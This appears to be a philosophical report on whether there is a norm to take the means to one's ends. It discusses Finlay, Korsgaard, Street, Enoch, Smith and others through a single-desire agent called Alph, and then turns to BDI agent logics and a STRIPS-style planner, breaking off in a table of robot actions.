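Finlay thinks there is no norm requiring us to take the means to our ends. He denies it to defend the view that all "oughts" depend on desires against rationalists, whose argument starts from that norm. He calls his position a heresy, though others have since taken similar ones. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections to the norm as special cases of wider doubts about whether we have to be coherent.

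His argument relies on two tests. The *reasonable expectation* test says that a command of pure reason must be evidently reasonable, so that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. The *possible violation* test says that it must be at least logically possible to act otherwise than the command directs. He begins with the simplest version of the means-end principle and repairs it each time it demands something unreasonable. Leaving out some intermediate repairs, the main versions are:

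| Version | Why Finlay rejects it |
|---|---|
| If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to do it. | The action may be beyond your powers or unknown to you, and you can't be expected to take every means. |
| If you desire an end and believe an action is the necessary means within your power, you ought to do it. | You may try and fail. You may also find the means unthinkable, and then you should give up the end. |
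| In that case, you ought to try to do it or stop desiring the end. | You can reasonably go on desiring an end whose means you reject. |
| If you *intend* an end and believe an action is the necessary means within your power, you ought to intend it or stop intending the end. | You cannot violate it. |

Against the second version, he imagines that he intends to give his wife a sapphire ring and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. Reason surely doesn't command him to steal it. Against the third, he imagines someone who values world peace but believes that the only means to it is to kill half the world's population. She should not kill them, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to stop valuing peace.

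The last version is close to the wide-scope requirement. Finlay thinks it is plainly reasonable and that people have it in mind when they call the means-end principle obvious. But he argues that it is obvious only because nobody can fail to comply with it.

### Can we intend an end without intending the means?

Intentions are intentions to act. Finlay argues that intending an end is therefore intending to act so as to bring it about, which already amounts to intending whatever is necessary for it. If Alph intends to gather stones, he intends to do what gathering them requires. It doesn't yet follow that he intends to fetch the wheelbarrow, even if he believes that gathering the stones requires this.

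The gap arises because we can intend an action under one description and not under another. Suppose someone in a dark room wants to spot the kitten on the floor so that she doesn't step on it. She believes she has to turn on the light and that doing so will startle the fish. She intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, though these are the same action.

Finlay explains the difference by treating an intention as a kind of automatic targeting. As circumstances change, the woman will adjust what she does so as to light up the room, but not so as to startle the fish. If the fish turns out to be asleep, she won't look for another way to wake it. She believes her action will help her see the kitten because it turns on the light. As long as she believes this, her efforts to do whatever is necessary will aim at turning on the light, and Finlay thinks this is all that intending to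 turn it on involves.

Rationalists will say that people often fail to intend the means. Finlay's main example is a smoker who resolves to quit and then has another cigarette. If he meant to quit at some point, he can still do it tomorrow, so he has not passed up a necessary means. If he resolved never to smoke again, Finlay cannot imagine him lighting up while still intending that. Either he has dropped the intention, perhaps for a new one to make this cigarette his last, or he is deceiving himself. He may still wish he were a non-smoker, but that is different from intending to be one. In Korsgaard's example, a woman means to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror at the last moment. Finlay says that by then she is no longer resolved to ride.

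Finlay is more troubled by intentions we forget. Alph may have intended all week to gather stones on Friday and then not think of it on Friday morning. Finlay suggests that this might be a failure of memory, and so a fault in Alph's beliefs, or that Alph didn't really intend, at that moment, to gather stones. He also says that rationalists don't usually have forgetting in mind when they describe people who fail to take the means.

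These replies seem right about many smokers, but they don't clearly cover the man singing in his burning hotel, who hasn't forgotten the fire and has no craving that might have changed his mind. If an intention disposes us to pursue a target, as Finlay says, the disposition could fail for one night while the intention remains.

Finlay claims that no combination of attitudes would count as violating the last version of the principle. If Finlay is right, not even an imaginary Alph could violate it, so it fails even the weakest of Lavin's requirements for a norm, that some kind of action would violate it.

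Finlay's argument doesn't cover the choice of a worse means. All his versions of the norm after the first concern necessary means, and Alph rarely has only one way to the stones. Suppose he knows that the east field gives him the better chance, but he sets off west for no reason. He has intended a means, so he complies with the last version of the norm. Yet he seems to have made the kind of mistake that the means-end principle is about. Finlay admits in a footnote that it may be irrational to choose an inferior means without good reason, and that this might give rationalists a way out. He says he would try to show that people cannot make such a choice either. That would be harder to believe than his claim about the smoker. We can describe the smoker as having changed his end, but Alph still wants what he wanted before, and walking west is an intelligible way to pursue it.

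### An "ought" for every desire

Finlay wants to keep saying that people ought to take the means to their ends. He thinks that every "ought" is relative to some end, which we usually leave unstated. When he watches a crime documentary and says that the murderer should have used a gun, he is speaking from the murderer's point of view, without sharing it, and means that a gun would have served the murderer's purpose better.

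Each desire therefore comes with its own "ought", which Finlay marks with a subscript. If Alph desires stones, he ought_stones to fetch the wheelbarrow, and if he also wants to stay dry, he ought_dry to stay out of the river. Unlike a command of reason, this "ought" doesn't depend on what he believes or is able to do. It also leaves room for permission. We can tell someone that if she wants to get to Alaska she ought to fly but may also sail, whereas a command to fly would rule out sailing.

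Whatever an agent desires, she ought, relative to that desire, to take the means to it. This generalisation looks like the rationalists' principle, but it has no authority of its own, because it only collects the separate "oughts", including those relative to ends that nobody has ever had. On Finlay's view, an "ought" has authority for someone only if she cares about the end. He thinks the rationalists go wrong by inferring that because there is always some "ought" to take the means, there must be one that doesn't depend on any of our desires.

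This is a good diagnosis of the inference from the second step of the challenge to the third. It also explains why Alph doesn't need a desire to take the means, since his desire for stones already supplies the only "ought" he needs. But that "ought" is relative to a standard, and it is equally true that, relative to the farmer's desire for peace and quiet, Alph ought to stay home. Finlay can reply that Alph cares about stones and not about the farmer's peace. That is true, but anyone who doubts that caring about something gives us a reason to pursue it will agree.

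Following Hume, he suggests that we can still call people irrational when they act on a violent or passing desire against their calmer and more lasting ones, like a footballer who angrily commits a foul that makes his team lose the match. An agent with only one desire cannot be irrational in this way. If Finlay is right about intention, Alph also cannot be irrational by intending to gather stones while refusing to do what he thinks necessary. Any failure of his would come from a false belief about the world or from bad luck.

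### Willing as commitment

Korsgaard agrees with much of this about desires. She thinks the principle that we have to take the means applies only when we *will* an end, which is something we do. When we will an end, we commit ourselves to realizing it, and so prescribe to ourselves the means it requires. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some norms bind agents because following them, or being committed to them, is part of being an agent.

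An example from James Skidmore makes the view attractive. On a Friday afternoon, a man says that he intends to spend the weekend at the ocean. He knows that the last bus leaves in an hour and that he has no other way of getting there. He won't take the bus, because he hates buses, but he keeps saying how lovely it will be on the beach. We would wonder what he meant by saying that he intended to go, rather than think that he had this end and merely disagreed with us about a principle.

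The man in Skidmore's example seems to show that willing an end *is* willing the means, in which case nobody could will an end without willing the means. Korsgaard avoids this by saying that willing an end involves prescribing the means to oneself, not actually taking them. The woman at the roller coaster has told herself to get on, but she doesn't. If Korsgaard is right, the woman violates a norm she set for herself.

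Finlay replies that when she turns away, she is no longer telling herself to get on. Korsgaard can answer that a person's state of mind at one moment doesn't settle what she wills. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that someone who wills an end wills it for other occasions too, including those when she will be tempted to give up. If she always gave in, she would never will anything. Her will would be no different from the impulses that happen to move her, and she would not exist as an agent.

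Finlay finds several gaps in this. If I lose my existence as an agent only by *always* giving way, I can give way this afternoon, just as I can skip brushing my teeth tonight. We can also ask what is wrong with not existing in this sense, since Buddhists and others have taught that we should give up the idea of a self. Korsgaard could say that we want to exist as agents, but then the norm would depend on a desire. Or she could say that reason commands it, but that command is less obvious than the one it was meant to explain. Past resolutions also don't generally bind us. Someone who resolved as a child never to make her own children eat vegetables isn't irrational when she serves them broccoli, even if she never formally took the resolution back.

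Ends that people pursue against their own judgment cause a different problem. A man decides to buy rum at midnight, though he thinks he shouldn't. If willing an end involves approving of it, he doesn't will to buy the rum, and the means-end principle doesn't require him to go to the only open shop. But he seems irrational if he knows about the shop and doesn't go. If willing an end doesn't involve approving of it, he has committed himself to something he regards as a mistake, and we need to explain why that commitment should require anything of him. Wallace sees a similar tension in our thinking generally. Since there is no real requirement to take the means to things we merely happen to desire, we are inclined to moralise the principle and apply it only to ends backed by more than desire. Yet we also criticise the man for not going to the shop.

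Korsgaard could say that his decision commits him only as long as he stands by it, so he can end the commitment by changing his mind and going home to bed. This seems to be her best answer, but it makes the commitment look much like the wide-scope requirement, which leaves open whether he has any reason to buy rum.

Alph makes no decisions of this kind, as far as we know. His desire and beliefs simply cause him to walk. If willing an end means prescribing something to oneself, he does not will to gather stones, and Korsgaard's principle does not apply to him. We could give him the ability to lay down rules for himself, but then his rule, rather than his original desire, would require him to fetch the wheelbarrow.

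### Valuing and taking the means

Sharon Street's version of constitutivism stays closer to desire. As a Humean constructivist, she thinks reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of a particular agent, and that no values follow from the standpoint of agents as such. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argues that taking the means seriously is part of what valuing something is. Suppose a woman says she has a reason to get to Rome, knows full well that she can get there only by buying a ticket, and says she has no reason whatever to buy one. According to Street, the woman doesn't really judge that she has a reason to get to Rome, so she isn't making a mistake about her reasons.

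Street holds that the means-end principle is neither one more thing we value nor a truth independent of our valuing. Someone can still fail to meet it, because she may not know what her ends require or may not have connected the facts she knows.

The man on the pavement is a hard case for Street as well. He judges that he has no good reason to buy rum. If valuing rum means judging that there is a reason to buy it, he doesn't violate her principle when he fails to go to the shop. She might reply that he thinks he has some reason to buy it and a stronger reason not to, which is probably true of most people who go out for rum at midnight. But we can imagine someone who thinks he has no reason at all to buy rum and sets out to buy it anyway, and he too seems to make some kind of mistake if he forgets where the shop is.

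Kantian constructivists, who think that some reasons do follow from being an agent, can pose a dilemma for Street. If she gives up the authority of the means-end principle, she can no longer say that people make mistakes by the standards of their own values, and her theory leaves her little to say about reasons. If she keeps it, she has to accept whatever follows from it. Staying alive is a necessary means to pursuing any end, and so, perhaps, is having a certain amount of freedom. It seems to follow that every agent has a reason to stay alive, whatever they want. This reason would be instrumental, but also categorical in the sense that it doesn't vary with the agent's ends.

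Street can accept the second option without much loss. Alph and the shell collector each have a reason not to walk off the cliff, but they have it because of what they want to collect. As with Finlay's subscripts, a reason that every agent has can still be relative to each agent's own end. It also tends to be a small reason. A person who wants only to be dead needs to stay alive just long enough to bring that about. Kantians can reply that being an agent may take more than survival, and that a further argument might show that each of us has to respect in others what we need for ourselves. If that argument worked, Alph would have a reason to spare the farmer. But it would have to do more than apply the means-end principle to Alph, since the farmer's life is no use to him.

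### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Street both explain the principle by what agents, or people who value things, are like. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever commitment is supposed to make someone one. If we tell the shmagent that he isn't really acting, he can reply that the label doesn't matter to him and ask why he should be an agent instead. In *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024), Leffler illustrates the worry with chess. The game has rules and an aim, but someone who would rather do something else can reasonably ask why she should play.

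Constitutivists usually answer that, unlike chess, agency is not something we can give up. If the shmagent asks his question in order to find out the answer, he is already taking a means to an end, and if he sets about giving up agency, that is itself an action. Enoch grants that we may be unable to stop being agents, but replies that someone who cannot leave a game might still play it half-heartedly and under protest, without regarding its aims as her own. Being unable to escape something is not a reason in its favour, just as gathering stones would be no more worthwhile if Alph could never lose his desire for them.

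Alph could answer Enoch that he has a reason to be an agent, because he wants "I am gathering stones" to be true and only an agent can gather anything. But this argument treats being an agent as a necessary means to his end, so it works only if he already has reason to take the means. Constitutivists may reply that no argument could avoid this, and that it is unfair to demand a reason for following the means-end principle, since there would be no reasons without it. Street could add that someone who takes nothing to be a reason has no reason to start doing so, because there is not yet anyone to have one.

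Leffler thinks that the worry survives in two newer forms. In the first, we imagine creatures who were never agents, and so have no agency to escape. They are intelligent, they deliberate in their own way, and they follow the requirement to intend the means except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. If the requirement binds only those for whom it is constitutive, it doesn't bind these creatures, although they seem sophisticated enough for us to criticise. A constitutivist might answer that they are agents who lapse once a week. This answer is available if being an agent requires only a general tendency to intend the means, but not if it requires a commitment to doing so without exception.

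The second form is aimed at constitutivists who say that being an agent is valuable, a view Leffler finds implicit in Michael Smith and Michael Bratman. They have to show that being an agent is better than being any closely similar kind of creature, not just that it has some value. Sometimes it isn't better, as when a burglar will kill your family unless you have an irrational set of attitudes. It is also hard to name a value that always favours the strict requirement over the one with the Tuesday exception. For Alph, only the amount he gathers could count, and if it is too dark to gather at two in the morning, he gathers the same amount under either requirement.

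One of Leffler's shmagents is a Martian whose movements we can ordinarily explain by his desires and beliefs, and who has no commitment to any principle. Alph fits this description. By Korsgaard's standards, he may have been a shmagent from the start, moved towards the stones without ever willing to gather them. We could say that her principle doesn't apply to him, but then it is hard to explain what goes wrong on the morning he sets off without the wheelbarrow he knows he needs.

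## What do theories of agency that rely only on goals leave out?

Whether Alph is an agent or a shmagent depends on what an agent is. The simplest answer, from goals-only theories, is that an agent is anything with goals and beliefs, which also settle what it has reason to do. On this view, Alph has everything an agent needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports that Candace Vogler observed that philosophers still assume by default that all reasons are means-end reasons, despite many refutations of this view. She infers that a compelling insight must lie behind it.

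A goals-only theory can make three different claims:

- **Explanation:** an agent's goals and beliefs explain what she does.
- **Reasons:** her goals, together with the facts or her beliefs about them, fix what she has reason to do.
- **Deliberation:** whenever she works out what to do, she is working out the means to goals she already has.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. On the sceptical reading, Hume accepted something like the explanation claim but denied that anyone has reason to take the means. Fehige bases reasons on desires but doesn't think reasons have to explain anything. He suspects that we often act on our reasons, but he would keep his theory even if we never did, and blame us for the failure.

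Alph's case best supports the explanation claim, because his desire and beliefs seem to account for everything he does. The deliberation claim is also true of him, or nearly true, but only because Fyfe gave him nothing else to think about, so it tells us little about a woman who is wondering whether to have children. His case does not settle the reasons claim, because people who agree on every fact about him still disagree about whether he has a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow.

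### The muesli packets

Even the explanation claim needs additions. According to what philosophers call the standard story of action, an action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by a desire for an end and a belief about means. In *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, Smith (2018) accepts the story but thinks this version, Donald Davidson's, is too simple. He imagines wanting breakfast and facing a supermarket shelf of identical packets of muesli. His desire and beliefs explain why he takes a packet, but not why he takes the one on the left.

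Alph has the same problem when two stones are equally good. We could say that nothing in his mind explains his choice, or we could follow Michael Bratman, who thinks that agents form intentions as well as having desires and beliefs. Alph settles on the left-hand stone, and this intention stops him from dithering, but it is not another thing he wants for its own sake.

Carl Hempel argued that explaining an action by the agent's reasons also requires supposing that she was rational. Without this addition, we couldn't explain why the ordinary Alph acts while the Alph who never takes the means to anything does not, since both have the same desire and beliefs. A goals-only theorist can accept both additions, an intention and an ability, without much trouble because they are still ordinary facts about Alph's psychology, but her theory would then no longer rely only on goals.

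### What expected utility theory adds

Expected utility theory is the most exact version of a goals-only theory. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks an option by adding up the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

*EU(option) = Σ (probability of the outcome given the option × utility of the outcome)*

The numbers need not stand for pleasure or for anything else the agent feels. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can always find utilities such that she prefers the option with the higher total. The conditions are:

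- **Completeness:** for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

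On what *Rational Powers in Action II* calls the "classic" conception of instrumental rationality, the central principle connects the pursuit of ends with the pursuit of means. This seems to be all that a goals-only theorist could want. Expected utility theory replaces that principle with a single ranking of options, which also covers risk and conflicts between goals.

But Alph's goal doesn't determine his utilities. Suppose one quarry would give him 30 hours of gathering this week for certain, while another would give him 70 hours or none, with equal chances. If his utility equals the number of hours, the risky quarry has the higher expected utility, 35 to 30. If it equals the square root of the hours, the safe quarry does, by about 5.5 to 4.2. An agent with either set of utilities wants only to gather stones, so we can't tell from "I am gathering stones" whether the seventieth hour matters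 as much as the first.

If Alph's utilities describe everything he wants, as a defender can say, then his preferences include more than his goal, just as they did when he also wanted to stay dry.

If the four conditions only describe agents, the theory doesn't apply to someone who breaks them, so it gives no basis for saying that she has made a mistake. If they are requirements, they apply to her whatever she prefers. Smith (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, likewise treats instrumental rationality as a requirement that desires and beliefs about means fit together. Such a requirement isn't one of the agent's goals, so the theory has the same problem with its conditions that desire-based theorists had with the means-end principle.

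### Fehige's toothache

Fehige defends the reasons claim with two examples. In the first, a man wants to get rid of a toothache and knows that only aspirin would help. Taking it would not interfere with anything else he wants, yet he doesn't think it advisable. We would suspect that he had a more serious problem than the toothache. In the second, a man correctly believes that taking an aspirin would serve none of his desires, past, present or future. If he asked why he should take one, it would be hard to know what to tell him.

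The toothache example is persuasive, but a value-based theorist can explain it too, because toothache is bad and that is a reason to end it. To find out whether the desire matters by itself, we need a case where someone wants something that nobody would recommend. Fehige accepts that a person who really wants to count blades of grass should do so if nothing else she wants is at stake.

For Fehige, a desire has to involve feeling, so not every state that moves people gives them a reason. If the thought that an action would maximise the number of garden chairs in the world causes someone to perform it, Fehige sees no reason there. A child who did everything necessary to get a new bicycle, but would take no pleasure in the thought of it, would be a kind of zombie about that desire. By this test, Fyfe's Alph may be a zombie about stones, so Fehige's defence applies to Alph only if we add that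 the thought of gathering them delights him.

Fehige also argues from what is good for people:

1. What is good for a person is getting what she desires.
2. It is rational for her to do what she believes is best for her.
3. So it is rational for her to do what she believes would best fulfil her desires.

For the first step, Fehige describes a writer who struggles through her last months to finish a book she wants people to read after her death. As soon as she dies, you throw the typescript away. Fehige thinks you have harmed her, although she will never feel anything about it. He counts pleasure as good for people too, but on his account everyone desires pleasure, so the first step already covers it.

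It is hard to say what the second step adds, although it sounds like common sense, since we call people stupid when they knowingly pass up what is best for them. If "best for her" means only "what best fulfils her desires", the second step restates the conclusion, and anyone who doubts that Alph has a reason to gather stones will doubt it too. If the phrase also implies that a person's good matters, and that desires matter because they determine that good, the argument starts from a value. A value-based theorist could then agree that a delighted Alph has a reason to gather stones, but would add that the farmer's good matters as well.

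### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive more from the idea of an agent. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that we have a reason to do something only if all fully rational agents would end up with desires that favour doing it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he gives up his argument that their desires would converge in this way. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their beliefs and desires as coherent as they can, but only one ends up a utilitarian. To say which of them started from the wrong premises, we would already need to know what is desirable.

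Smith's new argument starts from what Judith Jarvis Thomson called a goodness-fixing kind, a kind that comes with a standard for ranking its members. Hearts are one example. Their function is to pump blood around the body, so the best hearts pump enough and the worst hardly pump at all. Parasites are another example, because they live off their hosts and some are better at it than others. Smith thinks agents are also a goodness-fixing kind. An agent has the capacities to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it.

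The best agents, for Smith, are those who do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning that they would still have done it if things had been different. He then compares theories of reasons by asking how robust an ideal agent would be if each theory were true. On the Humean theory, our reasons come from the desires we would have if our own were general, coherent and unified, and if we knew all about the means. Smith finds three threats to such an agent:

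- **Irrationality in the moment.** She may see what she has most reason to do and want something else more. Smith therefore adds self-control. It could be as simple as pinching herself, if the pain brings her desires back into line.
- **Her own later desires.** Someone who wants stones this year and shells next year might bury the beach under stones. Next year she won't be able to do what she then has most reason to do.
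- **Other agents.** They may get in her way unless they happen to want compatible things, or are weaker than she is, or live far away.

The Humean can suppose that an ideal agent's desires always happen to harmonise with her later desires and with everyone else's. But then her success depends on luck, and the Humean can't criticise anyone whose desires don't harmonise.

Smith's solution is to give ideal agents two further desires. They want everyone to have the capacities of an agent, and they want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that person is interfering with others. They also live among agents who are ideal in the same way. On his view, what we have reason to do depends on what ideal versions of ourselves would want us to do. So we all have reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever our actual desires, and apart from that we have reasons to do as we like.

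The agent's ideal self acts as an adviser, not as someone to copy. Smith gives the example of a man whose only desire is to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, and his ideal self would eat the apple. But the man could resist the chocolate only by hurting himself. If that would hurt too much, his ideal self would tell him to eat the chocolate.

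### Does a one-desire agent fall short?

Alph falls short of Smith's standard, since he wants neither to help anyone nor to leave anyone alone, and he would kill the farmer to save an hour. But it doesn't follow that he is ignoring a reason. Smith thinks that kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks are agents, since their desires and beliefs explain what they do. They have motivating reasons but no normative ones, because they can't form the belief that someone who fails to act on a reason is open to criticism. Alph, as Fyfe describes him, has beliefs only about stones and how to get them. On Smith's view, then, he has no normative reason to spare the farmer or to fetch the wheelbarrow.

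If Alph could understand such criticism, without gaining a new desire, he would have a reason to gather stones and a reason not to kill the farmer. This fits what many people think about the case better than Fehige's view does. It also implies that no such agent can be ideal while it has only one desire.

The main objection is that an agent can, it seems, be good at realising its own desires without caring about anyone else's. A heart that works well doesn't help other hearts, and a good parasite may starve its rivals. Alph is more secure because other agents want not to interfere with him. His own desire not to interfere with them protects them instead, and he loses an hour with the stones because of it on the day the farmer blocks the gateway.

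Smith answers that we should compare whole conceptions of the ideal agent. If ideal agents must want not to interfere with one another, each is safe from the rest, whereas an agent who relies on being the strongest fails as soon as someone stronger turns up. But why should the standard for one agent depend on how well a community of such agents would do? It is also unclear that robustness is the right test of a theory of reasons. A theory on which we have reason to do only what we were about to do anyway would make ideal agents as robust as possible, because nobody could fail. Smith can say that this theory ignores the capacities that make us agents. But once we include those capacities, we are judging agents by how well they realise their desires, and by that measure a ruthless Alph in an empty valley does very well.

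Smith claims to have shown only that his conception is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best. He also leaves open how much the reasons to help and not to interfere weigh against the reason to do as we like. Even if Alph is a poor agent, we can ask, as Enoch did, why that should matter to him.

### An evening with a friend

All these theories assume that once we know the end, finding the means is a factual matter. O'Connell (2024) rejects this assumption in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, arguing that whether one action is a means to another depends on the agent's reasons for acting, which reveal what she takes to be good about her end. On his view, an agent who did not see her final ends as good in themselves could not successfully work out the means to them.

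Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to spend the evening with an old friend, and wonders whether going to the cinema together would count. It would if she values having him near, but hardly if she values his conversation, since they would sit in silence for two hours. To decide, she has to think about what is good about spending time with him, which she can't learn by studying cinemas.

A goals-only theorist will say that we described the woman's goal too vaguely. She wants either to talk to her friend or to be near him, and once we know which, whether going to the cinema would satisfy that desire is a matter of fact. This reply works if she already has one of the more specific desires. If she doesn't, something has to lead her from the vague desire to a specific one. On O'Connell's account, her view of what makes the evening worth having does this. The theorist can suggest a less demanding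 explanation, that perhaps the woman imagines both evenings and notices which one pleases her.

Alph has a similar difficulty when he picks up a stone and puts it back in the same place. He can't ask what is good about gathering, because he has no view about that. If O'Connell is right, nothing settles whether he has gathered the stone, and the same may be true of much else that we have been calling a means to his end. But his habits could settle it. If he always carries stones some distance and tries again when he drops one, that is good evidence that putting a stone back doesn't satisfy him. There will be borderline cases, such as a stone he moves by an inch, but these don't show that Alph has no end, because people who think their ends are good have borderline cases too.

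### The toy house

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, K. L. Sylvan argues that rational action doesn't fundamentally depend on fitting means to ends. Suppose you are building a toy house out of blocks for fun. Laying a block is part of building the house, so you are already doing what you wanted to do, rather than taking a means to it in the ordinary sense. Buying the blocks is a precondition, not a means. Sylvan thinks most of the steps we take are either parts or preconditions of what we want to do.

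Sylvan thinks that if we treated our own actions as mere means, we would be alienated from them, as if we were working our hands like puppets. Someone who eats each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing it won't enjoy it much, but they may enjoy every bite if they eat each one as part of eating the sandwich. The clearest cases of purely instrumental action, such as factory work done only for the wages, don't look like models of rationality.

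Sylvan replaces the relation "in order to" with "for the sake of". Someone can go to the fridge for the sake of getting milk, but we can also act for the sake of a person or a value, neither of which we bring about. Since "for the sake of" covers more cases, it belongs in the more basic explanation, much as a general law of force is more basic than a law about kicking balls. The chain of explanation has to end in something the agent values, such as truth, equality or happiness. A person who couldn't say anything about why he wanted the milk, or anything else, would seem lost or mad.

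Some of this is a dispute about words. If "means" includes parts and preconditions, as it does throughout this report, the toy house example includes many means. The point about alienation is more than verbal, but it applies less to Alph than one might expect. He wants to *be gathering* stones, so lifting each stone is part of what he wants. An agent who wanted only the finished pile would be closer to the factory worker. Even the walk to the shed needn't alienate Alph, since he has no other goals that it keeps him from pursuing.

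Alph can say that he fetches the wheelbarrow to gather stones, but he can't say why he gathers stones. On Sylvan's view, his skill with the wheelbarrow might be impressive, but it would not be practical rationality, because it doesn't reflect anything he values. A goals-only theorist can reply that every such explanation ends somewhere. A person who acts for the sake of truth may have nothing to add either, and it would be odd to call her rational but not Alph just because we also like truth. Sylvan's best answer is that this person values truth, whereas Alph is only moved towards stones. Quinn makes the same complaint about the man who turns on radios.

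The theorist can also point out that a more general relation may give us less guidance about what to do. Going east and going west would both be for the sake of gathering stones, so to explain why Alph should go east, we still have to mention that he is more likely to find stones there. Sylvan would count the question of where he is more likely to find stones as a theoretical one about the fields, but Alph needs to answer it to decide which way to go.

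### A simple agent or a defective one?

In *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram argues against the view that we can't reason about what to want in the first place. He grants that it is natural to think a decision can be supported only by its helping with something we already want, which is why the deliberation claim can seem hard to deny. But one of his grounds for rejecting the view, which Fehige quotes, is that the world is full of new and surprising things, which can make our existing aims obsolete. We therefore have to be able to learn new interests from experience.

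Suppose a woman who has never wanted to sail agrees to go sailing with a colleague to be polite. After several good days on the water, she concludes that sailing is worth doing and starts looking for a boat. She seems to have learned something about what to want, much as we learn from a few good meals that a restaurant is worth going back to.

Fehige has two replies. The first is that she may have wanted to sail all along, in the sense that the thought would have pleased her if she had imagined it vividly enough. The second is that even if she didn't, the new desire is good for her because it brings her more fulfilment. The first reply is hard to believe of someone who could not have imagined sailing properly until she had done it. The second is better, but it creates a problem for the single-minded agent.

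Suppose the last stones have gone, and Alph could take the pill that replaces his desire with a desire to sit in a field. For simplicity, Fehige counts an agent's future desires along with the present ones, and he thinks it right to change a desire if this brings more fulfilment overall. That seems to recommend the pill. But Alph's goal is not to have fulfilled desires, so if the pill is still the right choice, the standard that makes it right is not one of his goals. Fehige rules out changes so radical that the person with the new desires would no longer be you, and it is hard to say whether an agent with only one desire could survive losing it.

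Alph can't learn what to want from anything that happens to him, and his one desire never prompts him to try. Whether this is a defect depends on what he could otherwise do. Nothing is wrong with a magpie that never wonders whether shiny things are worth collecting. In a valley where the stones never run out, an agent built like Alph would get along well without Millgram's kind of reasoning. But a woman who could once take an interest in new things and now cares only about stones has lost that ability or stopped using it, and her friends would worry about her even if she gathered stones very efficiently.

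Fyfe's agent, Alph, is like the magpie and so is a good subject for the explanation claim, but a goals-only theory is supposed to cover the woman too. If Smith is right, they differ even in what they have reason to do, because Alph has no normative reasons at all, while the woman has a reason to gather stones. She also has reasons to help other people and leave them alone, though she no longer cares about those reasons.

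## What do artificial agents built to pursue goals show?

Alph has only the desire and beliefs that Fyfe gave him, so studying him more closely won't reveal anything new. We can learn more from machines that pursue goals, because we can read their programs. If something inside an agent turns its goal into a reason, a simple program should be a good place to look for it.

### When should an agent give up?

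One family of designs, called BDI, gives machines beliefs, desires and intentions. The designers drew on Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as partial plans that an agent has committed to carrying out. They needed rules about when to give up an intention, because a machine that reconsidered its plans at every step would get little done, and one that never reconsidered would keep attempting the impossible.

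Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Wooldridge (1994) explains it in *Cohen and Levesque*, a page from a survey of the field. An agent has a persistent goal if it has the goal that something will eventually be true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

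This definition fits Alph's means better than his end. He can have a persistent goal of getting the wheelbarrow to the quarry, and drop it when the wheelbarrow is there. But his end is to be gathering stones. While he is gathering them he believes that he is, so by this definition he doesn't have a persistent goal of gathering stones.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three kinds of commitment:

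- **Blind:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- **Single-minded:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer believes that it can.
- **Open-minded:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

They state these rules in a logic in which time branches into many possible futures. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. The symbol ◇ means "at some time, now or later". The single-minded rule is then:

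*INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) until (BEL(φ) or not-BEL(optional ◇φ))]*

Let φ be "the wheelbarrow is at the quarry". If Alph intends that the wheelbarrow will get there, he keeps this intention on every branch until he believes it is there or stops believing that any branch leads to its being there. If he hears that the only bridge has collapsed, he gives up. (The "until" is a weak one, which allows him to keep the intention forever if neither thing happens.)

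"Single-minded" has so far meant having one desire, but here it describes a rule for when to drop an intention. An agent with a hundred desires could follow this rule for all its intentions, and Alph could follow any of the three rules. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means to them. The single-minded rule doesn't apply to desires, so if the last stones disappear, it requires Alph to stop intending to gather them, but he may still want to.

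The rule also doesn't show that anyone ought to keep an intention. Rao and Georgeff use it to define a type of agent, so an agent that drops its intentions out of boredom belongs to another type rather than violating the rule. If an engineer builds a robot to follow the rule and the robot gives up too early, it is faulty only by the standard of the engineer's specification.

More surprisingly, the logic does not include the means-end principle. Rao and Georgeff wanted to allow for a patient who intends to have a tooth filled without intending the pain. So in their logic, an agent need not intend everything it believes will always accompany what it intends. But this applies to necessary means as well as side effects. Alph could intend to be in the east field, believe that he will never be there without having opened the gate, and not intend to open it, without breaking any of their axioms.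 The man singing in the burning hotel doesn't break them either. The axioms do rule out an agent that intends to perform a simple action now and doesn't attempt it. Something other than the axioms has to get the agent from the end to the means, and in a machine that is usually a planner.

### A small planner

Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) explain in lecture slides that a planning system takes a goal, the actions it can perform and a description of its environment, and generates a plan. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed STRIPS, an early planner, at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, and a robot called Shakey used it.

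Suppose we build a robot that can do four things:

| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the wheelbarrow | The robot is at the shed | The robot has the wheelbarrow |
| Walk to the gate | The robot is at the shed | The robot is at the gate |
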